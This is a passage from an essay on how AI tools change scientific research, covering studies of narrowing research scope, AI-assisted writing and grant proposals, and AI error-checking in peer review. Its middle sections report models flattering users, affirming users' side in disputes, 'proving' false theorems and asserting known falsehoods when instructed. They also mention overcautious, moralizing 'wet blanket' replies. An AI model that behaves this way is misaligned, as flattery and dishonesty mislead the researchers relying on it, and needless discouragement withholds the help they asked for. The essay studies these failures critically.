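The largest of these studies is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues, including James Evans, published in *Nature* in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where most researchers who write about AI are building it rather than using it.

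### How far apart the papers lie

The researchers trained a language model called BERT to recognize from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI, with papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Twelve experts then labelled a sample of 1,320 papers without seeing BERT's classifications. Three experts judged each paper, and they nearly always agreed. BERT scored 0.875 against their labels on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed AI papers and papers wrongly flagged.

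That is a good score, but AI papers are so rare that even a low rate of false positives matters. If BERT wrongly flagged one ordinary paper in 500, about 82,000 of the 310,957 papers it flagged would be errors, and a sample of 1,320 is too small to rule out that rate. Such errors would probably make AI papers look more like other papers than they are, so the errors are unlikely to have created the differences the team found.

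Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Among scientists who went on to lead a project, AI users did so after about 7.3 years and the others after 8.7. Papers on research that used AI had 1.33 fewer authors on average, and about two-thirds of the missing authors were junior scientists who had never led a project. So these teams might not include someone like the lab-mate who found the double-counted patients.

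To measure the range of topics, Hao and his colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, **p**, with 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found the centre of the group, **c**, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

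One eccentric paper can determine a whole sample's score, because the score depends only on the farthest paper. The repeated sampling reduces this problem. AI papers also had lower entropy, which is calculated from every paper.

### Papers that ignore their neighbours

Hao and colleagues also measured how often the papers that cite a given paper cite each other. If *n* papers cite it, there can be at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 citations among them. The share of these that actually occur, which the researchers called "follow-on engagement", was 22% lower when the original paper used AI. Suppose 20 papers cite the student's study of the blood-pressure drug. Of the 190 possible citations among them, perhaps 18 occur. A fall of 22% would leave 14.

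The missing citations matter for error correction because scientists often discover mistakes by comparing results that should agree. One of the 20 teams might find that the drug protects memory, while another finds no effect after accounting for missed appointments. If neither team reads the other's paper, both results can go unchallenged for years. Duplicated work can be useful as a replication, as Hao and his colleagues acknowledge, but only if somebody compares the two studies.

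They found some evidence of unnoticed duplication. Among 590 million pairs of papers that cited the same earlier work, pairs that didn't cite each other were usually further apart in subject than pairs that did. But the closest pairs that didn't cite each other were much closer than the closest pairs that did. They call this "lonely crowds". In Zollman's model, researchers who see less of each other's work can stay varied for longer, but here the AI papers had both fewer links and a narrower range.

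Some of the missing citations may have a more innocent explanation. The papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing other papers. A new method for reading scans might be cited by people who study tumours and people who study bones, who have little reason to cite each other. Fewer citations between them would then show that the method is widely useful, but not whether anyone checks the work.

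### What counted as AI

For most of the period, "AI" meant machine-learning methods for analysing data. The most common included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognize images. Hao and his colleagues analysed the years since 2023 separately and found similar patterns, but they call that analysis preliminary.

A scientist who asks ChatGPT to criticize her plan doesn't usually mention it in the abstract, so BERT would classify her paper as one without AI. By 2025, most papers by people who consult assistants were therefore probably in the comparison group, and we can't learn much from the 4.63% about the effects of consulting an assistant.

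Scientists also choose whether to use AI, so the researchers compared scientists whose early careers had been similar. Those who used AI still published more and received more citations. This makes the career benefits more credible, but it doesn't show that AI changed what anyone studied. The researchers also examined why AI papers cluster in certain topics. AI use was related to the amount of data available on a topic, but had almost no relationship with the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding.

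That is a plausible reason for the clustering, and it also makes the headline finding harder to interpret. If a department publishes 100 papers on many subjects and then ten more that apply machine learning to hospital records, the ten will be more alike than the 100, but the department will still cover everything it covered before. Its range has narrowed only if the researchers who wrote the ten would otherwise have studied something else. Hao and his colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, so they could not observe what those researchers gave up, and they say they cannot fully establish cause.

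Others have found that papers using AI are more original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined over a million papers and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth on measures combining novelty with citations. The study required ten years of citation data, so its papers also predate chatbots. The two findings are compatible because the first paper to apply a neural network to a particular disease makes a new combination, but a hundred such papers on a hundred diseases may all be novel in the same way.

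*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (Safari and Babaei, 2026) argues that researchers should study AI as a research method separately from chatbots that help with searching, framing and writing. The studies that separate the two rely mostly on traces language models leave in the text.

### More papers and wider reading

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for such traces in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and noted which words became more or less common. They used these differences to identify later abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They counted an author as a user from the first such abstract onwards.

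Authors who used a language model went on to post more papers than similar authors who showed no sign of using one. The increase was 36% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mostly social science and law). The gains were largest for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, at up to 89%, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time. Part of the increase may come from the method, since authors entering a productive period write more papers that the detector could flag.

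More papers mean more work for reviewers, who may also have lost prose as a clue to a paper's quality. Among preprints with no trace of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge care from prose will rely more on the author's reputation. Mistakes from famous laboratories would then get less scrutiny.

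The same study found that researchers who use language models read and cite more widely. In February 2023 Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. After that, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came through Google, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Authors who used language models also became about 12% more likely to cite books, and their references were four or five months newer and had 2% fewer citations. *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), a news article from the chemical engineering society AIChE, reports that the team counted only references it could confirm were real.

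This is evidence against the fear that chatbots send everyone to the same famous papers. But the team measured how conventional each author's references were, not how much references differed between authors. If a chatbot recommends the same obscure book to a thousand researchers and they all cite it, each reference list becomes less conventional, but the lists also become more alike. The preprints also stop in June 2024, before assistants could carry out long literature searches by themselves.

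### The same investigator, with more and less AI

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the study of grant proposals that Kellogg Insight described. It reduces the problem of cautious applicants by comparing each investigator's proposals only with that investigator's other proposals. The data were 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities and the public summaries of about 131,000 awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers ranked each summary by its distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before.

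Even within one investigator's work, the summaries with more signs of language model use were more similar to recently funded projects. When ranked by how much they differed from those projects, summaries with heavy use were about five percentile points lower than those with light use for NSF awards, and about four points lower for NIH awards.

This could have been a matter of style, as it partly was for the people who explained metaphors with GPT-4o. To check, Qian and his colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021. The wording changed a lot, but the average distance from earlier awards hardly changed, which suggests that the projects themselves had become more conventional. This test may not settle the matter, because by 2025 many of the earlier awards also contained AI-assisted prose, and a shared style could bring two such summaries closer.

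Investigators may also use a language model to write proposals for routine projects and write the ambitious ones themselves. Qian and colleagues could not rule this out, and they describe their results as correlations. Heavier use was also associated with a funding rate about four percentage points higher at the NIH, though not at the NSF, so NIH applicants have little reason to stop.

The effect that Qian and his colleagues found is roughly what one would expect if researchers take their projects from AI. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave AI research agents sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 proposals for new studies. The proposals in each research area were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same area, although the agents had been told to propose novel work. The gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Proposals from different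 models were also more alike than human papers were, so using different assistants would not fully restore a field's variety. But Tang and Yang measured the proposals before any scientist had rejected or changed them.

### The literature since 2022

If chatbots were narrowing research substantially, overall trends in the literature might have changed after 2022. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a change in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year and discipline, they drew random pairs of papers and measured how much the vocabulary differed within each pair. This difference stayed almost constant in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, as the field converged on deep learning, and this slowed slightly after 2022.

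Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to converge much faster after 2022, mostly because journals had begun to require standard statements about licences, data and authors' contributions. As a result, papers on unrelated subjects shared whole paragraphs. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, most of the convergence disappeared and the change after 2022 was no longer statistically significant. But they had only three yearly figures from after 2022, so they could have missed a modest effect.

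In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) looked for close matches between papers and reached a less comforting result. They compared more than 26,000 papers in eight fields with papers from the previous five years, searching for passages with very similar meaning but no run of five identical words. They always used the same number of earlier papers so that the growth of the literature would not create extra matches.

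| | 2015–2020 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a paper's text that resembles a recent paper | 0.43% | 1.34% |
| Pairs of passages that make the same scientific claim, per year | 26 | 139 |

A language model judged which passages made the same claim. The researchers detected a citation between the two papers in only about 5% of all matched pairs. In 2025 they found 1,310 pairs, and the later paper cited the earlier one in only 36 of them. This looks much like the lonely crowds that Hao and his colleagues described.

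Both results can be right. Two random papers in medicine have almost nothing in common, so the average distance between papers will barely change if a few more repeat something already in print. The close matches matter more for error correction, because authors who don't know about the earlier paper can't learn from its mistakes.

It is much less clear that chatbots caused the rise. It began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though it was steepest as AI-assisted writing spread. Doron-Arad and Mossel think language models may have accelerated an older trend, but say they have not established its main cause.

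Studies of single fields are no easier to interpret. Safari and Babaei analyzed 13,847 articles in information-systems journals and found that, after 2022, papers from countries where English is not dominant became more similar to recent work, relative to papers from English-speaking countries. The papers from non-English-dominant countries had been more distinctive, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. But Safari and Babaei ranked each article only against others from the same year, so they could not tell whether the field as a whole had become less original. They also did not know which researchers had used a chatbot.

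### Whether scientists need their collaborators less

Only one of these studies comes close to examining what happens when researchers ask an assistant instead of a colleague. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in or near biomedicine. Between 2022 and 2025, the average number of fields a scientist published in each year rose from 2.3 to 2.8, well above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30% to 36%. In the major fields, papers also became less concentrated on a few topics, so the scientists were not all moving to the same topics.

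Scientists who work across several fields usually have collaborators from several fields. This connection was weaker among scientists whose papers showed many signs of AI writing, and it weakened further after 2022. One interpretation is that a biologist who needs some engineering now asks an AI assistant instead of working with an engineer. If so, she may publish in engineering with no collaborator who knows which of that field's standard measurements are unreliable.

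However, the connection was already weaker for these scientists before chatbots existed, and they had always ranged more widely. After 2022, they also had slightly more collaborators than similar scientists, and from a greater variety of fields, so AI seems to have supplemented their colleagues more than it replaced them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that adventurous scientists were quicker to adopt AI and may have become more adventurous with it. Like Bianchini and Coroama, they also found that co-authors shared fewer credited roles.

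Kusumegi and his colleagues suggest that language models may also replace the informal advice that well-connected scientists give each other, such as how to design an experiment, and so help people who never had access to it. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, but papers rarely record such advice. The published record gives some reason to worry about duplicated work and safer proposals, but almost no evidence about whether researchers have stopped asking each other for advice, or what they lose if they have.

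## Whether assistants disagree when they should

The office-mate helped the student because he doubted her result and told her so. An assistant may have more information than he does about who takes pills, but that won't help her if it agrees with whatever she proposes.

### Where the agreement comes from

Developers train assistants partly on human approval. People choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to give answers that this model scores highly. If people like to hear that they are right, answers that agree with them will score well. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) cites earlier research in which both the human feedback and the models trained on it favoured persuasive answers that weren't true.

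A conversation can also encourage agreement. The student might ask an assistant why her drug protects memory, which assumes that it does. Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggest in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a model may treat such a question as a request for supporting examples, or may favour examples that are consistent with what the user has already said. They do not establish how much each cause contributes.

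The wording of a question can affect an assistant's advice even when the user states no opinion. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots policy dilemmas, such as whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate. The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the question described the policy as already in place, and about 34% of the time when it described the same policy as new. If advice about research works the same way, an assistant will tend to recommend whichever analysis a student is already using.

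The simplest way to measure sycophancy is to ask a question with a known answer, add the user's opinion, and see whether the model's answer changes. Batista and Griffiths cite a study of seven model families in which remarks such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. In another study they cite, models abandoned a correct answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

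### Agreeable advice

Many requests for advice have no correct answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with people, counting how often the models explicitly endorsed what a user had done. Their material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all of them, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51%. In the paper's final version, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

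In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a model. After eight rounds, people with the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic version's replies mentioned the other person less often. People nevertheless rated those replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who want people to come back therefore have a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

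Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* points out that the conversations were short. A quarrel with a friend is also very different from an analysis of hospital records. But the student, like someone describing a quarrel, would be giving her own side, and the sycophantic model's neglect of the other person resembles a failure to ask what else could explain her result.

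*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), people in the first experiment discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their views, challenged them or had no special instructions, while a control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The later experiments added other political topics and newer models. Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. They also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence.

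The third experiment tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. Some chatbots only validated or disagreed, and others presented facts about the topic. People enjoyed the conversation mainly because of validation, but they became more certain mainly because of a one-sided choice of facts. An assistant that stopped complimenting users could therefore still cause most of the increase in certainty. People also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which makes sycophancy hard for a user to notice.

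### A game with a hidden rule

Political opinions can't be checked against a right answer, so Rathje and colleagues could not show that agreement stopped anyone from finding out that they were wrong. Batista and Griffiths could, because they used a puzzle with a right answer, a version of the 2-4-6 task, which most of the scientists in the 1977 experiment failed to solve.

The psychologist Peter Wason invented the task in 1960. He told people that the sequence 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and they tried to find the rule by proposing other sequences. People tend to propose sequences that fit their first guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 eventually found the right one. Those who tested more sequences that contradicted their own guess tended to find the rule sooner.

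In Batista and Griffiths's version, an assistant based on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. The 557 participants all began with 2-4-6. They guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct, and received a new sequence, until they had made three guesses.

Suppose a participant sees 2-4-6 and guesses that the numbers go up by 2. An assistant told to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, which fits the real rule but gives the participant no reason to reconsider. An assistant told to contradict the guess might offer 2-8-14, which also fits the real rule but shows that the guess is wrong. A random sequence of even numbers might be 14-6-40, which shows that the numbers don't have to rise.

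| How the assistant chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default assistant had about the same effect as the one instructed to confirm, and participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most people in the random group still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they knew they hadn't found the answer. Most people with the default assistant also failed, but they became slightly more confident. In a fifth group, whose assistant praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule.

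Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that agreeable evidence can mislead someone who reasons perfectly. In a smaller game with numbers up to 10, only two rules are possible. The narrow rule requires even numbers that go up by 2 each time, which allows three sequences. The broad rule, which is the correct one, requires even numbers that rise by any amount, which allows ten. The player starts out thinking the two rules are equally likely, and assumes that each sequence is a random choice from those the real rule allows.

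The chance of seeing 2-4-6 is 1/3 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the broad one. After seeing it, the player gives the narrow rule odds of 10 to 3, or a probability of 77%. If the assistant then offers 4-6-8 because it fits that guess, the odds become 100 to 9 and the probability rises to 92%. But the player has learned nothing about the real rule, because the assistant chose the sequence to fit the guess. A random choice from the ten sequences the broad rule allows would have had a 70% chance of disproving the narrow rule.

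The general result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

where h is a hypothesis, d₀ is the first piece of evidence, and d₁ is the evidence the assistant picks to fit each person's guess. The left side is the average belief in h after the assistant's evidence, across people who guess each hypothesis as often as its probability warrants. It equals the average belief before, so in the small game it stays at 77%. A community could hold thousands of these conversations and be no closer to the truth, although most of its members would feel surer. UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a similar model in which the user also proposes a bolder version of the idea after each round of agreement, until confidence in a false belief approaches certainty.

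This differs from hallucination because every sequence the assistant offered was a true example of the rule. The student could ask for other studies of her drug and get five in which patients who took it lost memory more slowly. All five might be real and still have the same problem with people who keep their appointments.

The random list also did about twice as well as the assistant told to contradict the user's hypothesis. A sequence like 2-8-14 disproves "goes up by 2" but still fits "rises in equal steps", while 14-6-40 disproves both. If research works the same way, an assistant that argues against the student's hypothesis may help her less than evidence gathered without that hypothesis in mind. The colleague who knew about the changed memory test had evidence of this kind, because he had learned about the change on his own project.

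Confidence clearly held up better with the confirming and default assistants than with the contradicting one. The differences in how many people found the rule are less certain. The gap between the default assistant and the random list is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the default and contradicting assistants only just reached significance, and the gap between the confirming and contradicting assistants did not. The task took about five minutes, and participants had no stake in their guesses. The task also favors the argument, because almost everyone's first guess is narrower than the real rule, and examples that fit a narrow guess can't expose the mistake. GPT-5.1's examples may not reflect a tendency to please, since a teacher who wanted to make a pattern clear might also choose 8-10-12, but they would mislead the student either way.

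### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a researcher can ask a model to prove something that is definitely false. Petrov and colleagues altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to produce 504 plausible false statements. One original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered version was to prove that all its roots are real. GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it "proved" 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%.

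Some of these failures probably come from weak mathematical ability. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 48% of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original problem, but only 22% when it could. The second kind of failure is in a way more worrying, because the model could work out the truth and still went along with the user.

Petrov and his colleagues then told the models to check each statement before trying to prove it. This reduced the failures but did not eliminate them, and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by 34 percentage points. But most of the gains came from answers that proved the correct theorem without mentioning that the user's version was wrong. A user who skimmed such an answer could go on believing the false statement.

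*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar test at research level, using false versions of claims from mathematics papers posted between February and April 2026. A model passes if it recognizes that the statement is false or says that it can't prove the statement. The table also shows how the models did on ordinary research questions.

| Model | Ordinary research questions answered correctly | False statements handled correctly |
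|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on the ordinary questions, but GPT-5.4 correctly handled more than twice as many of the false statements. Mathematical ability therefore explains only part of the difference, and the rest may come from how each company trains its models. The test is harsh in that it asks for a proof without hinting that anything might be wrong, but a researcher who has made a mistake wouldn't know to give a hint either.

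### Whether the problem is shrinking

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4 on the false-statement test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common.

Progress has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever sets up the assistant) asked it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. This is also a failure to object, though not quite sycophancy, because the pressure comes from the system prompt rather than the user's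 opinion.

In October 2026, Hall and Hart published an experiment in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. According to Lee's (2026) Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, one chatbot validated people's views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

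Sycophancy therefore seems to be shrinking in at least some models, but it was still common in 2026. The evidence comes from different tests of different models, and some of it comes from companies assessing their own products. The rule-discovery experiment used GPT-5.1, which has since been succeeded by newer models, so results with current assistants may be better than the 5.9% found there.

More disagreement isn't always better, because an assistant's objections are less informative if it also objects to many sound plans. Suppose one research plan in five has a serious flaw, and an assistant objects to 80% of the flawed plans and 20% of the sound ones. When it objects, there is a 50% chance that the plan is flawed. If it objected to every plan, that chance would be 20%, the same as before the researcher asked.

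### Objecting on request

Assistants can argue well when a prompt tells them to. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots made people less certain and less extreme in their political views, which are hard to change. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people who used the challenging chatbot explained their thinking at greater length and felt they had learned more. Lee also mentions a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. An assistant that fails to object may therefore need different training or a different prompt more than greater ability.

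Persuading people to use these instructions may be the harder problem. Hall and Hart's participants enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A researcher who finds a critical assistant tiresome can change its settings in a few seconds, but the student still has to share a room with her office-mate.

An assistant that objects on instruction is also a kind of devil's advocate. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking. People who heard a devil's advocate tended to come up with more arguments for the view they already held. In the reviews cited by Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues, however, devil's advocates improved group decisions. Both findings may be right, since a devil's advocate could be better than no opposition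 but worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees.

If Nemeth's result carries over to assistants, a student who types "argue against my hypothesis" may not take the answer very seriously, because she knows the assistant would have objected to any hypothesis. She might then spend the conversation defending her result. An assistant that objects only when it finds a problem would give her more reason to listen, even if nobody can tell whether its disagreement is sincere. Some objections are useful whether or not they are sincere. If an assistant asks who takes the pills, for example, she can check the hospital records. An assistant might also help a person who sincerely disagrees with her make their case.

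The rule-discovery experiment suggests another approach. The student could describe her data without mentioning her hypothesis that the drug helps, and ask what might make one group of patients lose memory more slowly than another. Her question would then give the assistant no favoured answer to support. She would have to do this before becoming attached to her result, or at least remember to do it afterwards.

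### Objections nobody asked for

Even an assistant that wasn't sycophantic at all would usually wait for a question, whereas the student's lab-mate and the colleague at lunch offered criticism she hadn't asked for. She also decides what to show an assistant and when, so she is likely to show it the parts of her project that already worry her.

An assistant can still criticize what it sees without being asked. If the student uploads her program to get help with a graph, a good assistant may notice that some patients appear twice. An agent could go further and check every change to a laboratory's shared code and data, much as Brodeur and Barbarioli want agents to check papers at submission. That would come close to what the lab-mate did, and the agent wouldn't need a reason to borrow the code. But somebody has to set it up, give it access to confidential records and read its warnings, and people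 will stop reading them if most are false alarms. The agent would also miss a plan that exists only in conversation, which is the stage when objections are easiest to act on.

Colleagues also remember what failed. The colleague at lunch had never published anything about the changed memory test, so even a candid assistant could not have warned the student about it. An assistant that stores notes between conversations can remind the student of her own failed analyses, but it can't tell her about a colleague's unless the laboratory gives it shared notes or old project files. Even then, someone must have written down why the project ended. The post-doctoral researcher in Dunbar's study forgot within a week that a group had worked out his discovery, so researchers might forget why they abandoned a project just as easily.

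Memory could also make an assistant more agreeable. If it has stored the student's belief that the drug protects the brain, she can no longer get a neutral answer just by leaving that belief out of her question. A colleague remembers her opinion too, but he has opinions of his own and may have been arguing with her about it for years.

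## Whether assistants find the errors colleagues would find

An assistant can miss a mistake even if it never flatters anyone. The best way to compare assistants with colleagues is to give people the same work to check, with and without AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, randomly assigning 288 researchers to 103 small teams. Brodeur and coauthor Barbarioli want AI agents to check every computational paper at submission, so they had no obvious reason to hope that AI would do badly.

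### A day of checking published papers

Teams had seven hours to check a paper from economics, political science or psychology. They reran the paper's code to see whether it produced the published numbers, looked for errors in the code and data, and proposed two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result depends on a particular choice. Some teams had no AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. A third group had to do the work through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

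| | No AI | ChatGPT assisting | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the published results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

In their main analysis, Brodeur and colleagues compared teams assisted by ChatGPT with teams without AI on seven outcomes. The assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (p = 0.006), which are errors that could change a paper's result, such as a mistake in how the code defines a main variable. The two groups did about equally well on everything else. If ChatGPT made no difference and the seven outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 4% chance (1 − 0.994⁷) of at least one p-value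 that low. The result is therefore probably not a fluke, but a replication would be useful.

Results also varied a lot around the averages, and teams that worked without AI in the statistics program Stata found more major errors than any other group. The organizers had picked papers with coding errors they already knew about, and across all groups, teams missed about 85% of those errors on average. Assisted teams missed a slightly larger share than teams without AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

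People with an assistant may read less of the code, which could explain the gap. In later focus groups, members of assisted teams said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and did the thinking themselves. But people sometimes notice errors while doing small jobs. The lab-mate found the student's double-counted patients because he was adapting her code for his own study, and he might have missed them if an assistant had adapted it for him.

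However, the assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found slightly fewer errors than those that used it more, though there were too few teams for this to mean much. Compared with teams without AI, assisted teams seem to have fallen short mainly on mistakes in the statistical analysis, such as a mismatch between the variables in the code and those in the paper, which somebody has to read side by side to notice. They did as well at finding mistakes in how the authors had prepared their data, a category that would include double-counted patients.

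Motivation may have mattered too. Every participant became a co-author of the study, regardless of how well their team did. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that skilled programmers may have tried harder in teams without AI, while people with ChatGPT may have left some of the responsibility to it.

The teams worked between February and November 2024, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models often lost track of long files and invented explanations, and teams led by ChatGPT spent much of the day trying to get it unstuck. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what AI could do alone, and a current agent that can run code for hours would very likely do better. The finding about assisted teams may hold for longer, because it partly concerns what people stop doing when they have help. A more reliable model would find more errors, but people would also have more reason not to read the code.

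### Trials at two conferences

Machine-learning conferences have run much larger trials, partly because they struggle to find enough reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 that randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews for feedback from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly 19,000 reviewers received feedback, and 27% of them revised their reviews, compared with 9% of reviewers who were not selected. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times.

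The system commented on the reviews and did not look for errors in the papers. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed out where the paper already answered a question, and flagged rude remarks. Thakkar and colleagues kept it from suggesting new criticisms. It also rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because it had to be certain and quote the relevant passage before doing so. Clearer reviews probably help authors repair some mistakes, since an author can do more with "this assumption fails when the data are noisy" than with "not convincing". But the trial provides no count of errors found, and the feedback made no clear difference to which papers the conference accepted.

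A year later, the AAAI conference tried AI reviews of the papers themselves. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper in several stages, and could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work.

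Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and reviewers and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they had not considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own.

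Among the reviewers and senior committee members surveyed, about 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21% disagreed. But 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. In written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the trial was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

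These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and nobody checked whether the errors that impressed them were real. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### Planted errors and real ones

Experimenters have to know where the errors are to learn what a checker misses, so Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, one in each copy. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and planted 90 errors in five papers by members of their team. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) used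 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, and also tested their own system, Skepthical.

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google used 29 real errors, all faulty proofs and equations from papers that later needed a correction or retraction.

| Test | Errors | Best system's detection rate | False alarms |
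|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted, AI research | 60% (GPT-5) | 17% of flags, in a separate check |
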